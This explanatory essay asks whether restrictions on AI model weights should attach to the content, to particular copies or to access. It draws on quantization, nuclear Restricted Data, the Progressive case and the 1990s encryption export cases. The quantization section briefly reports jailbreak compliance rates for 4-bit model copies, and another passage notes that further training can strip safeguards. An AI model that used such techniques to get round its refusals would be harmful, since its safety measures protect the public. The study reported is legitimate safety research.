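# Whether restrictions on AI model weights and training data should attach to content or to each copy

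## What it means to restrict content, a copy or access

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture (which fixes how the numbers combine) and enough computing power can run the model. Developers keep weights in ordinary files, which people can copy, leak or send abroad. A government that wants to limit who has a powerful model or its training data therefore has to decide whether its rule attaches to the information, wherever it turns up, or to particular files and the people who hold them. The two designs differ once a second copy exists, because only a rule on the information automatically covers that copy.

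Suppose a developer keeps a file of model weights on a server and lets customers send it questions. A stranger has an identical copy on a disk at home, from a leak, and a government laboratory has another on a classified network. One could argue that a single rule should cover all three copies, since whoever runs any of them gets the same abilities. One could also find this absurd, because the developer made the file, the stranger has promised nobody anything, and the laboratory's copy is already protected by security measures that exist for other reasons.

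Some copies of AI models already run on classified networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, by then on a classified network, was running o3, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has not released. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to bring AI onto its classified networks, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. Nvidia's agreement centres on its Nemotron models, which outsiders can inspect and modify, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. A classified network can therefore hold a file that is also free on the internet, in which case the network and the work done on it are secret but the weights are not. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports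 that US agencies will be able to train Nemotron models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. If that data is secret, the government may refuse to release the new weights, even though the original model was free to download.

### Weights, training data and hosted access

According to NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, weights determine what a model outputs for a given input, and training sets them using a great many examples. These examples are the training data. A language model's training data runs to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The data and weights are stored in different files, and a rule on one need not cover the other. However, models retain some training examples closely enough for people to recover them, which is called memorisation.

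A closed-weight model is one whose developer does not release the weights. The public gets hosted access, which means that the model runs on a provider's servers and users send inputs and receive outputs through an app, a website or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers), and Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, called it the largest open-weight model in the world.

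The consequences of releasing a model's weights openly are hard to undo. People who download them can alter the model for far less than it costs to train one, remove its safeguards through further training, and run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it. A platform may delete the file, but people who already have it can still share it. NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Takedown requests are slightly more practical for large models, because these more often run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be contacted.

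Dries Buytaert, who founded the web software project Drupal, distinguishes hosted models from open-weight models by who controls them. With a hosted model, one company decides who gets access and when to update. With open weights, those decisions fall to a developer, a repository, perhaps a team that trains the model further, and whoever builds a product on it. In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) wants legal duties to follow that division, and would let a government block publication only if a model made catastrophic harm much easier and the block would reduce the danger. The second condition complicates any rule on weights, because it depends on what happens to the copies the rule does not reach.

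### Three kinds of restriction

The information in a weights file is a pattern of numbers, and a copy is a physical record of that pattern, stored in a particular place and held by someone. Destroying one copy does not destroy the information if other copies remain.

A content-based restriction is defined by what the information is or what it enables, and it covers every copy, whoever made it. If a court forbids anyone to publish the name of a child in a case, the ban applies whether a newspaper got the name from the court file, from a neighbour or by guessing. Such a rule can still apply after information leaks. Under *EO 13526*, the 2009 presidential order on US classified information, an unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify identical information. A rule on "the weights of model X" is defined by what the information is and covers only those weights, whereas one on "any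 weights that can help design a pathogen" is defined by what they enable, so it can cover models developed independently of X.

A copy-based restriction attaches to a particular file, medium or holder, so an identical file elsewhere may be unrestricted. A library can forbid readers to take a first edition out of the building while a bookshop sells the same text in paperback. A confidentiality agreement is also copy-based, since it binds the people who signed it.

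*What Colour are your bits?* (Skala, 2004) offers an explanation for why programmers tend to find copy-based rules strange. Such rules depend on what Skala calls "Colour", the status a file has because of its history, which nobody can see by looking at the bits. A friend of Skala's recorded John Cage's silent composition *4'33"* as an MP3, and insisted that compressing a file of zeros would not have counted, because a performer has to make the silence according to the composer's rules. A copy-based rule on weights also depends on Colour. An inspector who finds the file on a disk cannot tell from its bits whether the owner licensed it or stole it, and needs records of how the owner got it.

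An access-based restriction is a rule on who may use a model or dataset, whether or not they receive a copy. A cinema that admits only adults restricts access to a film in this way, since the audience watches it without receiving a copy. Similarly, an AI provider restricts access to its model when it refuses accounts from certain countries.

The three kinds of rule treat the file in the three places very differently. A content-based rule covers every copy, including the stranger's, however many other people have one. A copy-based rule can bind the developer without binding the stranger. An access-based rule governs the developer's customers and the laboratory's staff, but has little practical effect on a stranger who can use a disk at home without anyone's help. If the danger lies in what the weights can do, the content-based rule fits it best. But that rule requires someone to decide when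 two files have the same content, a problem the other two largely avoid.

### When two files hold the same model

Deciding whether two copies have the same content is a problem for model weights, though it poses little difficulty for a novel, because a reader can compare the words. Even a routine change in the size of a weights file can make it unclear whether the content is still the same.

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 2 terabytes. Developers often shrink such files by quantization, which rounds each weight to a coarser scale. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 different values, and the file size drops to 0.5 terabytes.

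Real files are close to this. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives 140 gigabytes for the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits. A quantized file also has to store scaling factors for small groups of weights. The main format that Kaya tested in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) uses 4.5 bits per weight with these included, which would make 0.56 terabytes for a trillion parameters. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier trillion-parameter model from Moonshot AI, uses 4 bits for only part of its network, and Willison put its size at 594 gigabytes.

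Computers usually compare files by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's bits, and changing a single bit gives a completely different hash. The 2-terabyte file and the 0.5-terabyte file have different hashes, so a rule that listed the hash of the first would not cover the second.

Yet the two behave almost alike. Kurtic and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, found that Llama 3.1 models lost little accuracy with 4-bit weights, about as little as with an 8-bit format that lost 1 to 3 percent per task. The pattern holds for much larger models. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026), a download of about 1.6 terabytes, is Kimi K3 converted from one mostly 4-bit format to another without further training. Across six benchmarks, the largest gap between the two versions was 0.8 percentage points. For *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026), NVIDIA converted the model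 from one 4-bit format to 16 bits and then to another 4-bit format. The largest gap was 1.8 points, in favour of the new file.

A 4-bit copy can behave differently from its original, though. Kaya compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), and its copy with 34.8 percent. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant answer, an automated judge found harmful content in 18.0 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies and 24.2 percent of its copy's. The third model showed no significant change. Even 8-bit copies, which were statistically very close to their originals, reproduced the original's reply word for word in only 7 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the model.

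"Behaves the same" therefore has to mean "gives close enough answers" rather than identical ones, and somebody has to choose the tolerance. A tight tolerance would exclude a 4-bit copy, while a loose one would include unrelated models. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that its model scored 94.5 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 94.6 percent, but it would be odd to treat the two models as the same content.

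Reordering a model's weights, without rounding them, can also change the file's hash while leaving the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Kimi K2 Thinking contains many sub-networks called experts, each with 2,048 hidden units in an arbitrary order. If two units are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the expert computes the same function, apart from tiny errors caused by adding numbers in a different order. One expert among 384 has 2048! possible orderings, a number with almost 5,900 digits. Moonshot AI points users to a way of unpacking the weights to 16 bits. Anyone who did so could then reorder the units to produce new versions of the file as often as they liked.

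### Harder cases

Further training changes a model's weights. A few hours may strip its safeguards and leave nearly everything else in place, while a very long run may leave little of the original's behaviour. No natural line separates an altered copy from a new model. A rule can avoid drawing one by covering every model descended from the original, but it then needs Colour again, in the form of records of where the model came from or one of the technical methods for recognising a copied model.

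Merged models are harder to classify. In the simplest kind of merging, a developer averages two models, A and B, so that each new weight is half of A's plus half of B's. The merged model may contain none of A's original weights, even though A contributed to every new one. If A is restricted and B is unrestricted, it is unclear whether the merged model should be restricted.

An encrypted file of weights can't be run without the key, but anyone with both has the whole model, so a rule has to attach to the file, the key or the moment when somebody has both. Models are also routinely split across machines, which makes it unclear what counts as a complete copy. According to SGLang's guide *Ling 2.5 1T*, running that trillion-parameter model at 16 bits takes at least two server machines. If the two machines were in different countries, neither country would have a complete copy. A rule that covered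 only complete files would miss both parts, while one that covered every fragment would restrict even a single layer that is useless alone.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It transfers ability without copying weights, and the new model can have a different size and architecture. A rule on the original model's weights, or on particular copies of that model, therefore does not cover distillation. A rule on abilities does, and so does a rule on access, which applies earlier in the process because whoever distils a closed model first has to get outputs from it.

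Training data raises the same problems in a milder form. People can filter, translate or reorder a dataset until no hash matches, but a human reader can often still recognise the records. Two laboratories that sequence the same virus can also get the same sequence without either copying the other, so a content-based rule on data will cover people who found the information for themselves. A rule on the exact weights of one model will hardly ever do this, because two training runs from different random starting points practically never end at the same numbers, and identical weights therefore nearly always mean that somebody copied.

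### The vocabulary of US export law

Much of the dispute over weights involves US export law, which gives ordinary words narrow meanings. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of goods, software and technology, including many with both civilian and military uses. University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* describes an export as a shipment or transmission of items out of the United States. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person obtains controlled technology or source code by inspecting an item or through a spoken or written exchange. A release inside the United States is a deemed export, which BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) treat as an export to the person's latest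 country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS's *Part 734*, information is published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it further, and published information falls outside the EAR, with a few exceptions. A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid, and many items subject to the EAR don't need one.

AI developers also speak of "releasing" a model when they make it available to the public. The legal meaning of "release" is different, and lawyers dispute whether hosted use can meet it.

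Some of these provisions are already relevant to the harder cases. BIS uses the term "access information" for decryption keys, network access codes and passwords, and anyone who uses them to cause a release of technology needs the same authorisation as for exporting it. For mixtures, the test is based on value. With some exceptions, foreign-made software is not subject to the EAR on re-export if controlled US software makes up no more than 10 percent of its value, or 25 percent for most destinations. This works tolerably for a program with a bought-in component, but it is much less clear how anyone would calculate the percentage for an average of two sets of weights.

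### Four questions for any restriction

Restrictions on nuclear secrets, encryption code, pathogen data and model weights differ widely, but answering four questions shows how each one works.

1. What does the restriction attach to? It may be the information, a particular copy or its holder, or the use of a model or dataset.
2. What does a leak do to it? The restriction may continue for everyone, continue only for those already bound, or lapse.
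3. Does it cover a modified copy? A 4-bit version is the easy test, and a merged or distilled model the hard one.
4. Does hosted use count? Someone who sends questions to a model on another person's server receives answers and no weights, and a rule may or may not treat that as receiving the model.

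## Nuclear secrets and classified information

US law on nuclear secrets is about as close to a purely content-based restriction as a rule can be. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" means all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. Data leaves the category only when officials declassify or remove it. The definition applies regardless of who produced the data or where it is kept.

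The regulations under the Act also separate information from its copies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—Introduction* defines "information" as the knowledge itself, regardless of its form, and "matter" as the document, email or other form that records it. Declassification can therefore apply to either one. If officials decide that a fact no longer needs protection, it is declassified in every document. If they remove a secret paragraph from one report, the rest of that report is declassified, but the paragraph stays secret.

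### "Born secret"

Most information is free to share until a government official restricts it, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment somebody creates it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this applies even to a student working alone. Their example is John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. The government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute.

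In practice, new data that fits the definition is presumed restricted until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart C—Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, the director may classify it only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director weighs seven criteria, including whether the information would help an adversary or a terrorist build a weapon, whether publication would benefit the public, and whether it is already so widely known that classifying it would discredit the system. The director cannot classify the information if significant doubt remains.

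Presumptions also apply to whole subjects. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives are presumed secret, even for retired weapons, while basic science and most civilian reactor technology are presumed not to be. Without such exceptions, the statutory definition would cover much of a nuclear power station's operating manual.

Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details. It is not obvious how this procedure fits with the presumption that such information is secret from birth. If a private physicist's design is already secret, it is unclear what the Secretary's decision adds, and if it becomes secret only through that decision, it was not secret from birth. The question matters for AI because private companies make nearly all the leading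 models.

Restricted Data has no expiry date. Another Energy Department official declassifies it, using the same seven criteria, and anyone may propose information for declassification. The department also reviews its classification guides, which list what is secret, at least every five years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”* points out that data moved out of the category to "Formerly Restricted Data", which generally concerns how the military uses nuclear weapons, is still classified despite the name.

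The Act's penalties are narrower than its definition of Restricted Data. According to Zhang and Henderson, they apply to people who communicate, receive or tamper with the data and either intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a person who is about to break the law, which the government tried against a magazine in 1979.

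### United States v. Progressive

*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and wrote an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) Judge Warren blocked publication of the technical passages, first with a temporary order on 9 March and then with a preliminary injunction on 28 March.

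The magazine argued that the article contained only what any diligent person could find in public. The government replied that some of it was new, and that the article would be dangerous even if none of it were, because it explained several concepts that nobody had published together before. On that view, a combination of facts can be restricted even when each fact is public.

Warren read the competing affidavits and found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb and absent from the public literature. The physicist Hans Bethe, the government's best-known witness, swore to the same thing. Bethe had been on the other side of such a dispute in 1950, when *Scientific American* burned 3,000 copies of an issue because the Atomic Energy Commission objected to his article on the hydrogen bomb.

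Warren added that finding and combining public facts takes skill, and cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The example supports the injunction less than it seems to, because if Taylor could do this, foreign weapons scientists could presumably do the same with Morland's sources.

Warren thought nobody could build a hydrogen bomb at home from the article, because the work takes a large industrial base and a team of scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He then based his decision on the harm a mistake could do. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, but wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war. Warren also distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers case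 of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Those documents were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute prohibited their publication.

The injunction lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the bomb's design in a letter to a senator, and a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September. The government then gave up its case, which was dismissed on 1 October (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). *The Progressive* ran the article in November (Parker, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, 2009).

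The Act covered Hansen's letter as fully as Morland's article, but the court's order applied to the magazine and the people connected with it. A content-based law still has to be enforced against one holder at a time, and a single newspaper made the order pointless by publishing the letter.

The appeal ended without a ruling, so no higher court decided whether the government may restrict facts that a person worked out without access to secrets. Warren did not have to decide whether an article made entirely of public facts could be Restricted Data, because he found that some of Morland's concepts were not public. Parker writes that the opinion still provides precedent, but it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and binds no other court.

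### Ordinary classification and leaked secrets

Most American secrets are not nuclear, and a presidential order governs them instead of the Act. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set the present rules, which were still in force in August 2026 according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a statement by ISOO, the office that oversees classification.

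Information becomes classified under the order only if four conditions hold. An official with the authority to classify must decide to classify it. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must fall into a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence sources. The official must also expect its disclosure to cause identifiable damage to national security. An amateur astronomer who works out the orbit of a spy satellite therefore holds no classified information, even if the same orbit is secret in an air force file. In Skala's terms, ordinary classification depends on Colour as well as content, because a fact's status depends on how its holder got it.

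The order is also more limited in time. Officials must set a declassification date, usually no more than 25 years ahead, and may not keep information classified indefinitely. But they can classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals a connection that the separate facts do not. The government argued something close to this about Morland's article.

Under Obama's order, a leak does not automatically declassify the leaked information or "similar" information. In November 2010, WikiLeaks and several newspapers began to publish about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. The White House budget office told federal employees and contractors that the cables remained classified and that they must not read them on unclassified government computers, although the public could freely read the published cables. The Air Force also blocked the *New York Times* website on its network.

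The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.13 Classification* requires defence contractors to keep protecting leaked information until the government tells them otherwise, and to report any employee who downloads it. The company must then clean up the "data spill", even when the same file is on millions of other computers. The order's own sanctions apply to officials, contractors, licensees and grantees, not the general public. Leaked information therefore remains classified everywhere, but in practice the order mostly restricts people it already restricted before the leak.

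There is a good argument for keeping a document classified after it leaks, even though doing so looks absurd. If publication ended the restriction, anyone with access to a document could declassify it by leaking it. An official who announced that a leaked file was no longer secret would also confirm that it was genuine. *Subpart B—Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, addresses the second problem directly by forbidding people with access to Restricted Data to confirm that something they see in public is secret or technically accurate. A leak does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, but the department will consider declassifying the information if the leak is authoritative or credible enough.

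### Weapon data from a model

A chatbot trained only on public text might give a user a workable design for a nuclear weapon. If the argument in the *Progressive* case is right, the answer could be Restricted Data even though no document in the training data was secret. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that the model would be legally liable for communicating it. They argue that Warren more or less inferred the magazine's "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the data. AI developers have also publicly warned that their models may bring nuclear risks, and a prosecutor could cite those warnings against them.

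"High chance" seems too strong. Morland chose every sentence of the article, and the editors knew what the government objected to before they tried to print it. A developer doesn't write or read most of a chatbot's answers, and a general warning about future models doesn't give it knowledge of a particular answer. The developer's position would be much worse if officials had told it that a certain question produced restricted data and it had left the model unchanged.

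Zhang and Henderson suggest that open weights might be born secret if the public can retrieve nuclear information from them. With a closed model, a filter can stop the information from reaching users, so perhaps only the outputs would be secret. On this view, because the filter is not part of the weights, the same file would be secret on Hugging Face but not on the developer's server, which makes the rule copy-based. This fits poorly with the regulations, which treat anything that "contains or reveals" classified information as classified matter. If somebody removed the filter, the file on the server would reveal as much as the public one.

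It is also unclear what it means for weights to contain a weapon design. A model might reproduce a passage from its training data, or it might work the design out from physics, as Phillips did. Nobody thinks that being able to do so made Phillips classified matter. Zhang and Henderson expected the risk to grow as models approached the level of undergraduate physicists, which the leading models have long since passed. If the ability to derive a secret were enough, every strong general model might eventually count as Restricted Data, even one trained only on the basic science that the department presumes to be unclassified.

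Zhang and Henderson raise the possibility that only the weights responsible for the nuclear information would be secret, much as a single paragraph of a report can be classified. But the weights that help produce an answer about bombs usually help produce many harmless answers too, so an official would probably have to classify the whole file or none of it.

A developer that wants to comply would struggle to find out what to filter. Classification guides go only to people who need to know their contents, and a cleared scientist who saw a suspicious answer from a model could not tell an uncleared engineer whether it was right. The largest companies can arrange for the government to test their models. Zhang and Henderson want clear thresholds and a formal process, because informal conversations with officials will not work for the many smaller developers.

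### Models trained on classified data

In 2026 the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The training would use copies of the models in a data centre cleared for classified projects, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military*. The Decoder adds that the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, that company staff would need security clearance to see it, and that the first tests would use unclassified data.

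Models on classified networks could already read secret documents. Reading a document doesn't change a model's weights, so the model keeps nothing from it once an operator deletes the conversation. Training on the document changes the weights, and the weights file alone may then be enough to reproduce the secret.

The closest existing rule is derivative classification. Under Obama's order, anyone who paraphrases classified information, restates it or generates it "in new form" has to carry the source's markings over to the new document, even if they have no authority to classify information themselves. The order does not mention training, but a model that can paraphrase a secret plan fits the description fairly well. There would also be a government interest, because the company would be producing the weights for the Pentagon, whoever owned them afterwards.

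A model would be awkward to mark. A person who writes a report from many classified sources has to list them and apply the longest period of classification among them, but can mark each paragraph separately. A model has no paragraphs, so a cautious official would give it the highest level of anything in its training data, and one Top Secret document among a million could make the whole file Top Secret. Even a model trained only on unclassified documents could be classified under the rule on compilations, because a model trained on thousands of unclassified supply records might reveal where a secret base is.

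Derivative classification handles modified copies better than a rule that lists particular files. A 4-bit version of a classified model is classified whether it counts as a duplicate or as the same information in a new form. For a merged or distilled model, officials must determine whether it reveals classified information, not how closely its weights resemble the original's. That may be very hard, because officials can't read everything a model might output the way they can read a whole report.

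Obama's order also covers hosted use, because it defines "access" as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". A user who can question a model about secrets in its weights has that opportunity without receiving the weights, and so needs clearance. The user also needs a reason to know the specific information, which is harder to ensure. A model trained on the files of twenty programmes could answer questions about all of them for someone cleared for one. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each programme, but it would lose much of the benefit of pooling the data.

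### One classified copy of a commercial model

The OpenAI weights at Los Alamos are a different case, because OpenAI trained the model for general use before the laboratory installed it on its Venado supercomputer in 2025. The copy on Venado can be bit-for-bit identical to a copy in OpenAI's data centre. Putting a copy on a classified network does not classify the information in it, which a private company produced for its own customers.

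The Los Alamos copy is still restricted by the rules for the machine that holds it. Security staff normally treat a disk that has been connected to a classified system as classified at that system's level until they have cleared or destroyed it. Hernandez (2026) reports in *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems* that a June 2026 presidential memorandum provides for baseline security requirements for all such systems and holds their owners and operators accountable for meeting them. These rules therefore prevent the operator of Venado from giving its copy to a visitor, but they do not restrict what OpenAI does with its own.

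This is sensible even though the weights are not secret. A disk from Venado might also hold researchers' questions, the model's answers or fragments of other files. The laboratory could compare hashes to prove that the weights were identical to OpenAI's, but that would show nothing about the rest of the disk, so keeping the whole disk inside is much easier.

If Los Alamos trained its copy further on weapon designs, the reason for the restriction would change. The new weights might be Restricted Data, which would make them secret on any disk, even one that had never been near a classified machine. OpenAI's original would remain unclassified.

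The rules on classified systems do little to prevent theft of the commercial model. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that as laboratories harden their systems, attackers have more reason to look for weaker targets elsewhere. A thief who wanted the original OpenAI weights would have a better chance of stealing them from a commercial data centre than from Venado.

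### Arguments about secrecy by content

Restricting content makes most sense when a second copy, or a second discoverer, would be as dangerous as the first. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) presents the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, including research done outside government. It suggests that the Act may have had some indirect success, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group having one. This is weak evidence that secrecy works, because a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get even for someone who knows how to build one.

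A more persuasive example comes from 1940, when physicists around Leo Szilard withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists made the measurement themselves, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough for key experiments. Mark and Scher cite a history suggesting that the German programme might have gone quite differently had its physicists seen the American result. Withholding information can thus delay even a very capable rival. The delay also depended on luck, because one correct German measurement would have made the secrecy useless.

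A delay may be very valuable, as Warren argued about the hydrogen bomb. But unlike someone with stolen nuclear secrets, someone with stolen weights needs only computers, which are on general sale. This makes it more important to keep dangerous weights secret, and it leaves fewer obstacles to their use if they leak. A content-based restriction would remain in force after a leak and would still restrain companies and others who obey the law, but it would not take the file away from anyone else.

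The main legal objection is prior restraint, in which the government stops speech beforehand instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume this is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That test would be hard to meet for research. Warren's case involved a weapon that five countries had already built, whereas the harm from a paper on training methods would usually depend on what other people later did with it. Mark and Scher think restrictions on releasing models would be easier to defend, partly because they doubt the First Amendment protects weights.

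Overreach is a practical problem as well as a legal one. The nuclear definition begins with "all data" and relies on officials to release the harmless parts, which they do slowly. ISOO reports a backlog of more than 1,200 appeals at the panel that hears declassification disputes, over half of which are there because an agency missed its deadline. In October 2026 the deputy secretary of the Pentagon wrote that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap vital data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Harper makes the same complaint from outside government in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. If every powerful model were presumed secret until an office cleared it, AI developers would face the same delays, and a model might well be obsolete by the time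 it was cleared.

Secrecy about public facts also prevents the people who know most from speaking. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a fission bomb boosted by fusion. Newspapers announced that the country had a hydrogen bomb, and American scientists who knew otherwise could not correct the story. A no-comment rule for AI would similarly stop a weapons scientist from reassuring the public that a widely shared chatbot answer would never work.

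Zhang and Henderson end by doubting whether restricting information is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments might do better to intervene further downstream. Phillips had reached a similar conclusion in 1976. He designed a bomb from public sources to show that the government needed to guard its plutonium better.

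## Encryption source code in print and on disk

Restricted Data is secret in any medium, but in the 1990s US export law on encryption depended on the medium. Anyone could send a book of encryption programs abroad, while sending the same programs on a floppy disk required a licence.

The programs were in source code, the form in which people write software. A compiler has to translate source code into object code, the instructions a machine runs, before a computer can run the program. The State Department licensed exports of encryption under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its rules for weapons, because encryption software was on the US Munitions List along with tanks and body armour.

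### The Karn case

In February 1994 Philip Karn, a network engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code for several ciphers. The State Department's *Response to CJ request for Applied Cryptography* (1994) cleared the book because it was in the public domain. Karn then asked about a disk containing the book's code. The department classified the disk as a "defense article" and rejected his two appeals.

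In its final refusal, the State Department (1995) distinguished technical data, which is information on how to build or use a weapon, from encryption software, which does the encrypting itself once somebody has compiled it "with little effort". The exemption for public-domain information applied only to technical data, so it didn't help Karn that the same code was on sale in bookshops.

Karn objected that the difference between the book and the disk was a few hours' work. His lawyers, Bass and Cooper (1998), in *Plaintiff's Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, put the work at 3.5 hours with a scanner and under 3 hours for a typist, before proofreading. They added that foreign websites already offered the files on the disk. They also cited Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a popular encryption program whose source code had left the United States legally as 14 printed books.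 More than 70 people in Europe spent over 1,000 hours turning the books back into software. The rule did impose a real burden, and the government could have cited those hours as proof that it was effective. But only one group had to do the work, once, and afterwards anyone could download the result.

Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, ruled for the government. The statute barred judges from reviewing what the department put on the Munitions List, which left only Karn's constitutional claims. Richey assumed that the First Amendment protects source code. The government was restricting the code because the spread of encryption would make foreign communications harder to intercept. That reason had nothing to do with the ideas in the code, so Richey applied the fairly lenient test that the Supreme Court had used for a ban on burning draft cards. He would not second-guess the President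 about whether copies already abroad made the control pointless.

Richey also considered it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn conceded that the book took more effort to use. Rationality is a very low standard, and Richey did not find that the distinction kept encryption from anyone.

Richey called the control "content-neutral", meaning that the government's reason for it was unrelated to the ideas expressed. It was still largely content-based in the sense used here, because it applied to any disk of working encryption code, whoever had made it, and only the exception for print depended on the medium.

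In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the EAR. His order based the control on the software's "functional capacity" and added that exports could do harm even where similar products were available abroad. The appeals court sent Karn's case back without deciding the constitutional questions, because the transfer had changed the legal basis of the control. The Commerce Department (1997) then did as the State Department had done and left the book uncontrolled but controlled the disk. It exempted three programs on the disk from the encryption control because they calculate hashes and don't hide messages.

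New rules in January 2000 made publicly available encryption source code freely exportable in practice, and Karn let the court dismiss the case as moot. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), he wrote that he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes". No higher court ruled on the difference between the book and the disk.

### Bernstein and Junger

Two other cases challenged the controls more broadly. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish the source code or the paper describing it. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Patel (1996) held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. In 1997, she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's version.

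The Ninth Circuit agreed with Patel in 1999, on narrower grounds. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose protection just because a computer can also run it. They declined to extend this reasoning to object code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended before the court ruled again, so the best-known decision treating code as speech has no legal force.

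Peter Junger, a law professor, lost in an Ohio district court in July 1998, and the judge expressly disagreed with Patel, according to the law firm Venable (1998). The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming, but that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in restricting it.

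The legal scholar Orin Kerr thought this reasoning was too broad. A padlock is also an excellent way to convey how that padlock works, but nobody considers padlocks speech.

The government can sometimes restrict code even if it is speech. Richey assumed that Karn's code was speech and upheld the control. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that source code for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an injunction against distributing it, because the injunction targeted what the code did.

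### How publication removes software from the EAR

The exclusion for public information predates the dispute over AI, and its background is partly constitutional. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit read the ITAR's controls on technical data narrowly to avoid a conflict with the First Amendment, and the State Department later adopted that reading. The EAR had a similar exclusion for publicly available technology and software, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) still denied it to controlled encryption software. The 2000 rules had therefore made public source code easy to export without removing it from the regulations.

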